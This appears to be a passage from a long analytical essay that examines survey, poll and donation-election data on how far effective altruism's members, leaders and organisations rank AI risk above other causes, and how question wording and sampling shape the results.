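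Most respondents (65%) did not give AI the top rating. The published figures can't show whether a majority would choose AI if they had to pick one cause. Some respondents who gave no cause a top rating might pick AI, and others who rated AI and global health equally high might pick either.

A majority of respondents rate AI as at least a near-top priority, but majorities rate three other causes that highly too. Many of the same people give high ratings to both AI and global health. If 70% rate each cause at least near-top, at least 40% must rate both that highly. Many respondents evidently consider both causes important, rather than favouring one and dismissing the other.

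AI falls short of a 75% supermajority on any plausible reading. Even if everyone who rated AI at least near-top put it first in a forced choice, including those who rated global health as high or higher, AI would get only about 70%.

Opinion is more divided on some of the lower-rated causes. For climate change, 35% of respondents gave a top or near-top rating, but 38% thought it should get only some resources or none. For every cause on the list, a few respondents gave the top rating and a few would give no resources. Even so, at least half of respondents thought each cause deserved significant resources or more.

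### Dividing a budget

The survey team has also asked people how they would divide the movement's resources, which tests the largest-share claim more directly. Only one version of the question listed AI risk separately, in a supplementary survey that about 600 people took between December 2023 and January 2024. On average, they gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk, 18.7% to farmed animals, 16.0% to other existential risks, 5.1% to wild animals and 7.3% to everything else.

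AI came second, behind global health. AI and the other existential risks combined would come first, with 39.2%, but that total reflects concern about pandemics and nuclear war as much as concern about AI.

The team also used a statistical model to estimate how many people would give each cause their largest share, counting ties. The estimates were about half for global health and 37% for AI. The 37% is probably the best available estimate of how many members accept the largest-share claim across all causes, though it comes from a small survey and includes people who put AI only joint first. The team also estimated that no more than about 10% would give AI nothing, so few members reject it as a cause outright, but 37% is too few for a consensus that it should come first.

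In the 2024 survey, the team used broader categories and asked what percentage of the movement's resources should go to each. Ballan gives the averages as 35.0% for longtermist causes "including global catastrophic risks", 36.6% for near-term causes focused on humans, 24.3% for near-term causes focused on animals, and 10.0% for anything else. These add up to 105.9%, perhaps because people who left a box blank don't count towards that box's average, so the 1.6-point gap between longtermist and near-term human causes means little.

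Opinions varied widely around these averages. For every category, a few people would have spent the whole budget on it, and others would have spent nothing. The 35% for longtermist causes also covers pandemics, nuclear war and other risks, so it doesn't show exactly how much people would have spent on AI.

### Differences by engagement

Respondents place themselves on a five-point scale of engagement. In Rethink Priorities' 2019 definitions, a mildly engaged person might have read a few articles or spent about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website. A highly engaged person might help lead a local group or work for an organisation aligned with the movement. In most of its analysis, the team compares the top two levels with the other three.

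In 2024, highly engaged respondents gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7% among less engaged respondents. The gap was larger for near-term human causes, to which the highly engaged gave 29.6% and the less engaged gave 45.8%. The highly engaged also gave somewhat more to animals, 26.1% on average. They rated AI, animal welfare and movement building higher than other respondents did, and rated climate change and global health lower.

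The 2022 survey had already shown the same split. Among highly engaged respondents, AI had the highest average rating, and 47% gave their highest rating to a longtermist cause but not to a neartermist one, while 13% did the reverse. Among less engaged respondents, 26% favored longtermist causes in this way and 31% favored neartermist ones.

The headline averages therefore depend on the share of respondents who are highly engaged. The 2024 figures imply that highly engaged people made up about 57% of those who answered the budget question. If they were only 20% of the whole movement, and both groups answered as they did in the survey, the averages would be about 32% for longtermist causes and 43% for near-term human ones. A tie would then become a clear lead for near-term human causes, though the 20% is only an illustration because nobody knows the true share.

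But even among the highly engaged, support for AI is not overwhelming. They would give less than two fifths of the budget to all longtermist causes combined. In the supplementary survey, they, like other respondents, gave global health a larger average share than AI, though by a smaller margin.

Engagement was the strongest predictor of how people rated causes in 2024, though it may still have been a weak one. In 2019, Rethink Priorities tried to predict people's choices from their engagement, gender, diet, politics and the groups they belonged to. Members of LessWrong, a group blog central to the rationality community, had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI a top rating that otherwise similar non-members had. Yet the models explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in people's answers. People who work for an effective altruist organisation are more likely to favour AI, but their jobs don't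 reliably predict their views.

### The ideas that go with a high rating for AI

Since 2022, respondents have also rated their agreement with some ideas common in the movement. In 2024, people who rated AI highly tended to agree with four of them: that effects on the very long-term future matter most, that interventions with a low chance of a very large benefit are worth supporting, that one should be roughly neutral about risk even if this raises the chance of achieving nothing, and that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. They tended to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics.

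These ideas had much less to do with how people rated biosecurity or nuclear security. That is surprising if one thinks of AI, pandemics and nuclear war as existential risks, because the argument from future generations applies to all three. One possible explanation is that pandemics and nuclear war are familiar dangers that people with many different outlooks want to prevent.

Only one of the four ideas had majority support in 2022, when 66% of respondents were comfortable with low-probability, high-impact interventions. On whether the long-term future is the most important consideration, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed. Risk neutrality had 37% in favour and 41% against, and the statement about digital minds had 27% in favour and 43% against. These views had barely changed by 2024. In 2020, 68.5% agreed with an earlier statement of longtermism, but the change in the question may explain some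 of the difference.

About 70% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority in 2024, while fewer than half agreed with the statement about the long-term future. At least a quarter or so must therefore have rated AI that highly for reasons other than a belief that the long-term future matters most.

One reader of the 2024 results asked whether AI counted as a longtermist cause. The reader wrote that many effective altruists expect dangerous AI within ten years, so they can justify worrying about it without appealing to people born a century from now. If respondents with this view put AI in the near-term category of the budget question, the 35% for longtermist causes would understate support for work on AI.

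The survey team replied that it had not classified AI as either longtermist or neartermist in 2024. In earlier years it had used a statistical method to group causes that the same people tend to rate highly, and had used those two terms as convenient names for the groups. People might favour a group's causes for some other reason, such as a different attitude to uncertain evidence. But the team doubted that many people who prioritised AI had used the near-term category, because those who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as others did, and less to near-term ones. They were also more likely to agree with the statement about the long-term future.

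The difference in budgets is good evidence of which category people put AI in, but weaker evidence of why they care about it. That category explicitly included global catastrophic risks, so someone who feared an AI disaster in 2030 but had no particular interest in distant generations would naturally have put the money there. The link with the long-term statement is better evidence of people's reasons, but it is a tendency with many exceptions.

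## Does the answer change with who is asked and how?

In a smaller survey in 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that also does AI safety research, asked about 250 effective altruists to rate a list of causes from "very unpromising" to "very promising". They rated global health and development, animal welfare, and work on cause prioritisation and effective giving highest. They rated AI risk and existential risk in general lower, although most still considered AI at least somewhat promising.

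AE Studio recruited respondents through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible person who took part. It sought people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Most respondents were over 30, and about 65% had been involved in effective altruism for at least two years. The group was much smaller than the roughly 3,000 people who rated causes in the 2022 EA Survey, but it appeared committed by these measures. In the EA Survey, committed people are the ones who favour AI.

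The donation may have affected who answered. AE Studio ran a parallel survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One respondent said he took part because members of a training programme had shared the link while the programme was short of money. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 participants had said they were involved with that programme. An animal charity's supporters could have shared the link to the other survey for the same reason, though there is no sign that they did.

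### What "promising" means

The EA Survey's team objected in the comments that AE Studio had overstated its finding. In the team's much larger samples, global poverty was at most slightly ahead of AI, and animal welfare was well behind both. AE Studio answered that the EA Survey reaches a broader group, including people still deciding what to work on. The EA Survey team then looked only at respondents who worked for an effective altruist organisation (more than 500) or did direct work on a cause (about 800). Both groups gave their highest ratings to AI and biosecurity, so a difference in commitment can't explain the disagreement.

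AE Studio also pointed out that the questions differed. A respondent can call every cause "very promising" without contradiction, whereas the EA Survey asks what resources each cause should get, which makes people think about trade-offs. This fairly describes how the questions feel to answer, but the contrast is weaker than AE Studio assumed, because the EA Survey also lets people call several causes the top priority.

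The EA Survey team thought "promising" was the harder word to interpret. People might use it for something young that could grow, so they might call a small field more promising than a large one they would give more money to. This could help explain animal welfare's high rating. It doesn't explain global health's rating, as the team acknowledged, because global health is one of the oldest and largest fields in philanthropy.

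"Promising" could also mean "likely to succeed". Someone who thinks AI is the greatest danger of the century, but sees little that anyone can do about it, might rate it below malaria nets, which have a long record of saving lives. That person would accept the largest-risk claim but reject the next-dollar claim. Giving each version of the question to a random half of the same sample would show how much the wording matters. Comparing two surveys of different people can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the sample. AE Studio itself said it would trust the EA Survey's ratings more as a guide to action, because that survey had a larger sample and a more precise question.

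The two sides also disagreed about how to interpret views on longtermism. In AE Studio's sample, about 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been positive and 35% thought it had not. About 25% wanted those causes to be the movement's primary focus, and 45% did not. AE Studio at first called this "lukewarm". The EA Survey team replied that someone can put AI first personally and still want the movement to have no primary focus, or can support the causes but think the shift was badly handled. In the team's own data, respondents split between a group that tended to agree with longtermism and one that tended to disagree.

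Part of the gap between the surveys probably comes from who could take part. AE Studio's survey of effective altruists excluded people involved in technical alignment work, because alignment researchers had their own survey. This makes sense for comparing the two groups, but it removes many of the people most likely to rate AI a high priority. The EA Survey includes alignment researchers who consider themselves part of the movement.

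### What members think other members think

AE Studio also asked its respondents what they thought the community as a whole believed. Respondents expected AI and existential risk to be rated highest. On a scale from 1 to 5, they predicted an average rating of 4.43, but their own ratings averaged 3.84. AE Studio says the misjudgement was particularly large for AI, which most respondents found "somewhat promising" but expected others to find "very promising". They also expected more than 40% of members to welcome the shift towards longtermism, and more than 40% to want longtermist causes as the main focus. The actual figures were 30% and 25%.

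Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most people in a group misjudge what most of the group thinks. For example, in a lecture nobody follows, each student sees that no one has asked a question, concludes that everyone else has understood, and stays quiet too.

A view can look dominant in this way without anyone lying. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 40 put AI first and write three posts each, while 60 put something else first and write one post each. Readers see 120 posts that put AI first and 60 that put other causes first. If they judge opinion by what they read, they will think two thirds of the group puts AI first. Some of the 60 may then keep quiet to avoid an argument they expect to lose, which makes AI's apparent lead larger. An anonymous survey can correct the mistake if it reaches the quiet members.

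AE Studio suggested that its respondents may have judged the community by large funders such as Open Philanthropy, which it thought valued work on existential risk more than ordinary members did. Prominent organisations could have a similar effect. Members know when 80,000 Hours puts AI at the top of its list, but they have no comparable way of learning what a few thousand other readers concluded.

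Another possible explanation is that the predictions were better than they look. Respondents were guessing about the whole community, but AE Studio compared their guesses with a sample that left out the technical alignment researchers. Including them would narrow the gap but probably not close it. If AI averaged 3.84 among 250 people, and all 125 alignment researchers belonged to the movement and rated AI 5, the combined average would be (250 × 3.84 + 125 × 5) ÷ 375, or about 4.23, still below the predicted 4.43. Reaching the prediction would take about 260 such people, more than the original sample. The ranking of the causes is less certain, because a smaller addition might have been enough to move AI past global health.

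Respondents who predicted that AI would come first were right about highly engaged members in the 2022 EA Survey, but wrong about that survey's full sample, in which AI and global poverty tied. Perhaps they thought of "the community" as the people they meet at conferences or read online, and mistook that group's views for those of the whole movement.

Misjudgements of this kind are not limited to AI. The same respondents overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much members value high intelligence compared with qualities such as a strong work ethic. Alignment researchers wrongly expected their colleagues to predict AGI within five years, but judged quite accurately which research directions their colleagues favoured. To correct this, AE Studio suggests that groups regularly predict their own opinions, ideally by guessing the full spread of answers, and check the results. A single guess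 is ambiguous, because one person may give the expected average and another the most common answer.

AE Studio's evidence for pluralistic ignorance about AI is suggestive, but it comes from one modest sample with an awkward boundary. It is still a good reason to discount a member's statement that "everyone" in effective altruism agrees about AI, since members had that impression in 2024 and it was at least exaggerated.

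### Polls on the Forum

Polls on the EA Forum are another way to ask members. They give quick results but little control over who answers. In *Community Polls for the Community*, Aldred (2025) asked EA Forum users on 1 May some of the questions that leaders had answered at the Meta Coordination Forum, an invitation-only meeting of people who run or fund the movement's organisations. One statement was that the movement should promote AI safety ideas more than its other ideas. Another was that it should put more effort into building particular fields, such as AI safety or global health, than into building effective altruism.

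In the comments, two users explained their doubts about the statement on promoting AI safety. One considered AI safety extremely important but thought "other EA ideas" was too broad a category to rank below it. The other thought AGI was probably far off and that nobody could do anything useful about its safety yet. A tally would have put their answers close together, although only the second user doubted that AI is urgent.

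A third statement was that some neglected cause deserves more than 20% of the movement's resources. Several users agreed and suggested causes including wild animals, insects and the treatment of non-human beings after AGI. Eleven people commented. All but two of the polls had closed by 3 May, earlier than Aldred had intended, so people who happened to visit the site in those two days were more likely to vote. None of the statements was about whether AI should come first.

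The Forum's staff also hold debate weeks, in which users place their avatar on a line between strong disagreement and strong agreement with a statement. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, set out the one for March 2025. Users had to say whether, on the margin, it was better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. "We" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth, including machines, so if AI systems killed every human and went on to live good lives, that would count as survival. The vote was therefore not about whether AI risk should come first, although it may sound that way.

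William MacAskill pointed out in a clarification on the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) page that most AI safety work counts as improving the future under this definition. This is because an AI takeover would usually leave some intelligent life behind. He expected few people who understood the statement properly to agree with it.

*Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) collected comments from voters who read the question very differently. One thought AI risk deserved the most attention but voted against prioritising extinction risk, because he thought intelligent life would survive most AI catastrophes. Another argued for prioritising extinction risk because he thought that AI was likely to kill everyone soon and that the AI left behind would have no moral value. A third found the definition of extinction so far from ordinary usage that he ignored it. One voter put the chance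 of extinction, as defined, far below 1% this century, while another put it above 50% within five years. Several more disagreed about whether the future would be worth having. Two people who both put AI first could therefore vote at opposite ends of the scale, so the average vote is not a useful measure of support for prioritising AI.

*Propose a debate topic, I'll run one* lists the earlier debate weeks. In July 2024 users debated whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority, and in October 2024 whether an extra $100 million would do more good for animals or for global health. *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) says the March 2026 debate was about whether a future in which AI goes well for humans would also go well for other sentient beings. None of these debates compared AI risk with another cause.

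The October 2024 vote is still a useful model. Its 564 voters had an average position of 0.70 on a scale from 0 (full support for global health) to 1 (full support for animals). This is a clear lean toward animals, though it doesn't mean 70% of voters sided with them. Two months later the EA Survey opened, and its respondents rated global health higher than animal welfare. The Forum's voters may have been a different set of people, but the question was also different. Someone can believe both that global health should have the larger total and that the next $100 million would go further in animal welfare, which is a much smaller field. Asking the Forum's question about AI and global health would directly test the claim about where the next dollar should go, and the EA Survey's ratings are a poor guide to the result.

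### Where Forum users send money

Forum users have also voted on how to divide a real, if small, pot of donations.

| Year | Voters | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 341 | Rethink Priorities; Charity Entrepreneurship's fund for new charities; EA Animal Welfare Fund |
| 2024 | 485 | Rethink Priorities; EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project |
| 2025 | 314 | EA Animal Welfare Fund; Shrimp Welfare Project; Against Malaria Foundation |

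None of the nine places went to an organisation devoted to AI risk. Rethink Priorities comes closest, but it works on many causes.

In the 2023 election, voters divided points among the candidates. Charities that work across causes received 30% of the points, animal charities 30%, those reducing catastrophic risks 22% and global health charities 18%. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI and other existential risks, was second on the initial count but fell to fourth after the organisers eliminated weaker candidates and redistributed their points. Only 28% of voters gave it any points, compared with 33% for the Animal Welfare Fund. The election looks much less favourable to work on AI and other existential risks than a supplementary survey by the EA Survey team that winter, in which respondents allocated 39% of the movement's budget to it.

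Voters' comments help explain why. Several worked on existential risk but wanted their donation to go elsewhere, because they thought AI safety needed people and other fields needed money. One voter who worked on AI risk gave points to animal charities to show that animals belonged at the centre of the movement. Another backed poverty and animal charities after "thinking a lot of people would put money on longtermist options". If many voters reason like this last voter, a mistaken belief that AI is dominant can reduce the vote for AI.

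The organisers switched to ranked ballots in 2024. They eliminated the candidate with the fewest first places, passed those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeated the process until three winners remained. According to *2024 donation election results* (2024), PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, had 43 first places. The Shrimp Welfare Project had 36 and Rethink Priorities 32, but both won because about half of all voters ranked them, while only 166 of the 485 ranked PauseAI US. Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, ten put PauseAI US last, twice as many as for any other charity. Some of those ten may consider AI the greatest risk but think that campaigning for a pause is the wrong response, so the result is clearer evidence of a split over PauseAI US's approach than of a split over AI.

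The winners of the EA Forum's 2025 Donation Election shared about $15,200. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reports that 44 people donated to the pot, while 314 voted on where it should go. According to the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)* (2025), candidates had to be charities or have a charity as their sponsor, and had to post during a week set aside for explaining what they would do with extra money. These rules bring the vote close to the next-dollar claim, but they exclude AI safety groups that didn't post or didn't qualify.

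According to *Donation Election 2025* (2025), only people with a Forum account from before 24 October could vote. The organiser of the 2023 election thought its voters were probably heavier users of the site than average. Their money went mostly to animals, global health and research, even though heavy users ought to resemble the EA Survey's highly engaged respondents, who rate AI above other causes. Either the Forum attracts a particular kind of engaged member, or engaged members answer differently when asked where a few thousand dollars should go, or both.

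### People who leave

All these figures describe people who still take part in effective altruism. Matt Reardon argues in an essay that many who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, a shift he calls closer to a tidal wave than a trend. His main example is a retreat of about 25 people, held by a local group that had dropped effective altruism from its name. Most of the programme was about AI, and only three or four people were vegetarian, when he would once have expected about 70%. He says he fictionalised the retreat, so it conveys an experienced insider's impression but can't show how many people have changed their label.

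Other members think the movement has become too preoccupied with AI. In Rethink Priorities' community health survey, published in March 2024, 22% of respondents dissatisfied with effective altruism mentioned its choice of causes, and 16% mentioned an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. The two figures largely overlap, because the survey team treats the complaint about AI as mainly part of the broader one. Some dissatisfied people will do less or leave, though others may stay.

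The two kinds of departure shift measured support for prioritizing AI in opposite directions. Suppose a movement has 100 people, 40 of whom put AI first.

| Who leaves | People left | Of whom put AI first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 10 who put AI first | 90 | 30 | 33% |
| 10 who put another cause first | 90 | 40 | 44% |
| Both groups | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |

Nobody in the table changes their mind. AI's share falls in the second row because its supporters have stopped using the label, even though they may be working on AI more than before. It rises in the third because AI's critics have left the movement. In the last row, a fifth of the movement has left but the share has barely changed, so a steady share doesn't show that membership is stable. In general, the share rises if AI's supporters are less common among those who leave than in the movement as a whole, and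 falls if they are more common.

People who stay but do less have a different effect. Suppose the 100 are split evenly, with 25 of the 50 highly engaged members and 15 of the 50 less engaged members putting AI first. Ten highly engaged people who prefer other causes then tire of hearing about AI and stop going to events. Support for AI among the highly engaged rises from 50% to 62.5%, because 25 of the remaining 40 put it first. Among the less engaged, who now number 60, it falls from 30% to 25%. The total is still 40%, but the gap between the groups has nearly doubled. Some of the difference the EA Survey finds between more and less engaged members could have arisen this way, rather than because involvement persuades people that AI matters most.

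It is unclear which effect has been larger. AI's average rating in the EA Survey rose between 2022 and 2024. That rise understates the growth in support among everyone the movement has influenced if many people who prioritize AI had already stopped answering, and overstates it if disillusioned critics had. Some people in both groups probably still respond.

Counting everyone in AI safety as part of the movement wouldn't solve the problem. Reardon says he has met graduates of a popular introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware that existential risk was a concern. The field also includes people who work on discrimination or fraud by AI systems, and many who were never connected with effective altruism. It would be better to trace people who answered earlier surveys, including those who have since dropped the label, and ask them which cause they now put first and, if they left, why.

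## Do the movement's leaders and organisations put AI first?

The main evidence on what leaders think comes from surveys tied to one invitation-only meeting. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which also runs the movement's main conferences, has organised it since 2016. According to the EA Forum's *Meta Coordination Forum* page, CEA first called it the Leaders Forum, then renamed it the Coordination Forum in 2020 to emphasise coordination over leadership. It has been called the Meta Coordination Forum (MCF) since 2022.

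In several different years, the organisers asked leaders what percentage of the movement's resources each cause should get over the next five years. Their answers show whether leaders think AI should get the largest share.

| Year | Who answered | AI | All longtermist causes | Near-term causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 33 of 56 people surveyed | Close to the 2024 figure | 54% | 24% |
| 2020 | Number not published | 28% | About 50% | About 24% |
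| 2023 | 41 of 45 people invited | 47% | About 74% | About 26% |
| 2024 | 25 of 39 attendees | 27% | 45% | 46% |

AI had the largest average share in all four years, but never a majority. The figures marked "about" are sums of smaller categories. Most of the share not shown for 2019 and 2020 went to "meta" work, such as building the movement. The Forum's page lists several memos from the 2025 meeting but no survey, so the 2024 figures are the latest.

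### Who counts as a leader

The 2019 respondents included six people from Open Philanthropy, four from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied existential risk, and a few from animal charities. None of the organisations on the published list worked mainly on global poverty, although the list left out three very small organisations. Critics on the Forum objected that the invitees were disproportionately from longtermist organisations, and that readers would think the results represented the movement's leaders in general.

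CEA's director largely agreed. One staff member had drawn up a long list with outside advice and three had voted on the names, so he thought the result was probably biased by whom they knew. He said it was fair to see the attendees as people CEA's staff thought it useful to bring together, not as the definitive list of leaders. He also admitted that CEA had promoted longtermism in somewhat underhand ways in the past, which gave people reason to be suspicious. However, CEA had invited people from some of the missing organisations who didn't fill in the survey.

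The 2020 meeting leaned further in the same direction. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes in its *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) that the meeting had a narrower focus and a greater concentration of staff from longtermist organisations. Even this group would have given AI only 28%.

Todd also compared the 2020 answers with a very rough estimate of how the movement was already dividing its money and labour. The leaders' ideal share for AI was 28%, about twice the current 13%. Their ideal share for "broad longtermist" work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, was 9%, about nine times the current 1%. Todd concluded that broad longtermism was the most pressing gap. But AI was further below its ideal in percentage points, so the same answers can support giving the next dollar to either cause. Choosing between them requires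 knowing how well each field could use more resources, which the survey didn't cover.

### From 47% to 27%

In August 2023, 38 of the MCF's invitees answered the question about causes, giving an average of 47% to reducing existential risk from AI. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports an average share for AI of 26.8% in September 2024. This drop may not mean that leaders had become less keen on AI.

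Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If both groups had been random samples from the same population, answering the same question, a gap of 20 points would be at least four times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. But the groups weren't random samples, and they answered different questions.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of attendees | Key people in organisations that build the movement | Similar, with a focus on branding and funding decisions |
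| What they divided | "Resources" | "Financial resources" |
| Number of categories | Six | Roughly a dozen |
| Category for movement building | None | Yes; it received 10.2% |

The 2023 question asked what the movement's work should be "in service of". A student group that recruits AI safety researchers could therefore count towards AI, whereas in 2024 it might have gone under movement building. Removing movement building and research on cause prioritisation (about 5.5%) from the 2024 answers and scaling the rest up to 100% raises AI's share from 26.8% to about 32%. Counting all movement building as work on AI would instead raise it to 37%, which is still below 47%.

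Adding categories to the list can also lower the share each one gets. Someone with no strong views who split the total evenly would give AI 17% with six categories but 8% with twelve. In 2019 the list had two entries for AI, one for work that assumes advanced AI will come soon and one for work that assumes it will come later. Neither averaged 20%, although AI as a whole came first.

Nobody in 2024 gave AI much more than about 45%, which is less than the average answer a year earlier. This also suggests that the form mattered. If only the guest list explained the difference, nobody who responded in 2024 would have been as enthusiastic about AI as the average respondent in 2023. That is possible with 25 people, but it seems more likely that the form's longer list lowered the highest answers.

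The word "financial" may also have affected the answers. A leader who thinks AI safety has enough money but too few people would give it a bigger share of "resources" than of "financial resources". One 2023 respondent commented that the right split for funding would be very different from the right split for the thousand most engaged members.

The 2024 attendees were also asked to divide "resources", with no mention of money, among broader areas. They gave 45.2% to longtermist causes, 23.8% to near-term causes focused on animals and 22.6% to those focused on humans. In 2023 the longtermist categories had received about 74%. The drop suggests that the 2024 group was less longtermist, but the form could have contributed here too. Four of the six categories in 2023 were longtermist, so an even split would have given them 67%, whereas in 2024 longtermism was one option alongside two near-term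 ones.

The organisers got better evidence by asking both groups how far they agreed with the same statement: "We should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas." Opinion was divided in 2023. In 2024 agreement was more than a point lower on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant difference, and slightly more people disagreed than agreed. The wording of the budget question can't explain this, so either the second group contained different kinds of people or some leaders had changed their minds about promoting AI safety.

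Moss and Sleegers warn that the difference may reflect who was invited more than any change in beliefs. Some of the 2024 attendees were there because they worked in communications or fundraising, and such people may well favour a wider spread of causes than those who run AI programmes. A change in attendees could produce the whole fall in AI's share. As a hypothetical example, suppose one kind of leader gives AI 55% and another gives it 15%. If the first kind fell from 80% of attendees to 30%, the average would fall from 47% to 27% without anyone changing their mind.

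To find out whether leaders had changed their minds, the organisers would need to compare answers to the same question from people who attended both meetings. Until someone publishes that comparison, the fall from 47% to 27% isn't evidence of a change of mind, or against one, since several leaders could have changed their views without it showing in the averages.

The earlier surveys are another reason to doubt a simple decline. AI's share was about the same in 2019 and 2020 as in 2024, so 2023 was the exception. By contrast, between 2019 and 2024 global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% and farm animal welfare from 9.5% to 15.2%, while research on cause prioritisation fell from 9.4% to 5.5%.

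These averages don't show how many leaders put AI first. In 2023 the standard deviation for AI was 18 points, so answers of 29% and 65% would both have been unsurprising. But no other category averaged more than 14%, so most respondents very likely gave AI their largest share, and the proportion who did may well have passed a 75% threshold. The 2024 group is harder to judge. Its answers ranged from about 5% to 45% for AI and from about 5% to 40% for global health, so at least one person must have put another cause above AI.

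Respondents in 2024 had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two commented that they had felt rushed. In 2023, many leaders said their organisations deferred to Open Philanthropy to some extent, so their answers may not be independent.

### Do leaders agree with members?

Benjamin Todd (2020), in *New data suggests the leaders' priorities represent the core*, responded to the complaint that leaders' priorities differed from the movement's. He compared the budget leaders chose in 2019 with the top causes respondents chose in that year's EA Survey, grouping respondents by engagement.

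| | Longtermist | Meta | Near-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders, average budget | 54% | 20% | 24% |
| Members at the highest engagement level, top cause | 48% | 28% | 24% |

About 450 respondents were at the highest level. Adding the next level down lowered the longtermist share to 43% and raised the near-term share to 33%. At the middle level, global poverty and climate change were the most popular causes. Todd concluded that the real divide was between the movement's core, which he estimated at one or two thousand people, and people who were new or only moderately involved. He found a similar match between leaders and EA Forum users, and made the same comparison again in 2021.

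The match is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks because, as Todd acknowledged, the two groups answered different questions. Suppose every leader and every member thinks AI should get 30% of resources and no other cause should get more than 20%. The leaders' chart would show AI at 30% and the members' chart would show it at 100%, even though the groups agree completely. Similar charts can likewise come from groups that disagree.

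Todd also raised the possibility of circularity, since the survey's description of the highest level mentioned working for an organisation aligned with the movement, and people who aren't longtermists may find such jobs harder to get. Commenters added that members who disliked the emphasis on longtermism might have become less involved, leaving a core that agreed with its leaders. Todd replied that this would be a different problem from leaders failing to represent the core. One commenter thought they knew many more people who had been persuaded by longtermism than people who had left because of it. Another wrote that they might look like a convert but had stayed agnostic and put the community's preferences ahead of their own.

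Later surveys allow a fairer comparison between leaders and members. In the EA Survey team's supplementary survey, members said how they would divide the movement's resources among categories much like those the leaders had used a few months earlier.

| | Leaders, August 2023 | Members, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 47% | 23% |
| Other existential risks | 19% | 16% |
| Global health and other near-term human causes | 14% | 30% |
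| Animals | 12% | 24% |
| Everything else | 9% | 7% |

Leaders gave AI twice the share that members did, and gave about half as much as members to people and animals alive now. The two groups largely agreed about existential risks other than AI. Even the highly engaged members in the same survey gave global health a larger average share than AI, so leaders differed from more than just casual members. At least for 2023, this contradicts Todd's view that the movement's core shares its leaders' priorities.

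The gap looks smaller a year later. Leaders at the 2024 meeting gave longtermist causes 45%. In the EA Survey that opened three months afterwards, highly engaged members gave them 39% and less engaged members 30%. This is also a reasonable comparison, since the categories were nearly the same. Highly engaged members were closer to the leaders than to less engaged members. The leaders' lean towards AI and other longtermist causes appears in both years, but its size depends heavily on which leaders CEA invited.

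The MCF's organisers also put many of their 2023 questions to the wider community. Michel, one of the organisers, reports that only 36 people answered, because the survey was advertised in a single Forum post, and that they are probably not representative. Asked whether the movement should focus more on building particular fields, such as AI safety or global health, than on building effective altruism, these respondents averaged 4.1 out of 7 and the leaders 4.7. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance.

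### A poll inside one organisation

In April 2023 a CEA staff member ran a quick anonymous poll of colleagues at a retreat, and 31 of about 40 responded. One question, which 30 people answered, asked which causes should be key priorities for effective altruism. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Cause | Number choosing it |
|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk in general | 27 |
| AI existential security | 26 |
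| Preventing catastrophic pandemics | 25 |
| Farmed animal welfare | 22 |
| Global health | 21 |
| Other existential or catastrophic risks | 15 |
| Wild animal welfare | 11 |

The typical respondent chose five causes, and just two people chose only existential risks and other longtermist causes. AI got one more vote than pandemics, and everyone who chose pandemics also chose AI.

Another question let people tick several statements about AI. Twenty-three people, about three quarters of respondents, ticked one saying that reducing existential risk from AI should be a top priority for the movement or for CEA. Only 13, fewer than half, ticked "I think AI is the single biggest issue humanity is facing right now". Leaving a statement blank doesn't prove that someone rejected it, but reporting only the first number would give a misleading impression of the staff's views.

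Most of the staff polled didn't think the movement was overdoing AI safety. About six did, and similar numbers thought it was overdoing animal welfare and global health. Nine said they were mostly deferring to others about AI, and 17 wanted to learn more so they could form their own view or defer less. Seven leaned towards thinking that colleagues would stigmatise some of their opinions about causes. The person who ran the poll found no clear pattern in which causes those seven favoured.

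### What organisations have declared

80,000 Hours has changed its stated position the most. In 2020, according to Todd, it planned to put about half of its effort into its priority career paths, 30% into other work on the problems it listed, and 20% into other problems, such as global health and factory farming. Todd noted that this split matched the priorities of the movement's core. In 2025 it turned to AGI, a much narrower focus than highly engaged members had wanted for the movement as a whole in the survey a few months before. But an organisation can specialise in AI without thinking that everyone else should, so its ranking of problems is better evidence that it puts AI first than how its staff spend their time.

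CEA considered specialising but decided against it. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger set up a group to discuss questions that included how far the movement's institutions should organise around particular causes. According to the *Update on cause area focus working group*, its members came from Open Philanthropy, CEA and 80,000 Hours, and included William MacAskill. They met only twice, partly because they had trouble finding disagreements that would affect what anyone did. But three members wanted CEA to replace its general effective altruism conferences with ones about specific causes, and five did not.

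The leaders at the 2023 MCF also leaned against making the conferences cause-specific, though on average they would give AI nearly half of the movement's resources. Their other answers help explain why. They agreed that AI safety should include many more people who are not effective altruists, that most AI safety outreach should not present effective altruist ideas, and that most effective altruist outreach should discuss AI safety. Someone with these views can want AI safety to grow mainly as a separate field and still want effective altruism to remain a place where people compare causes.

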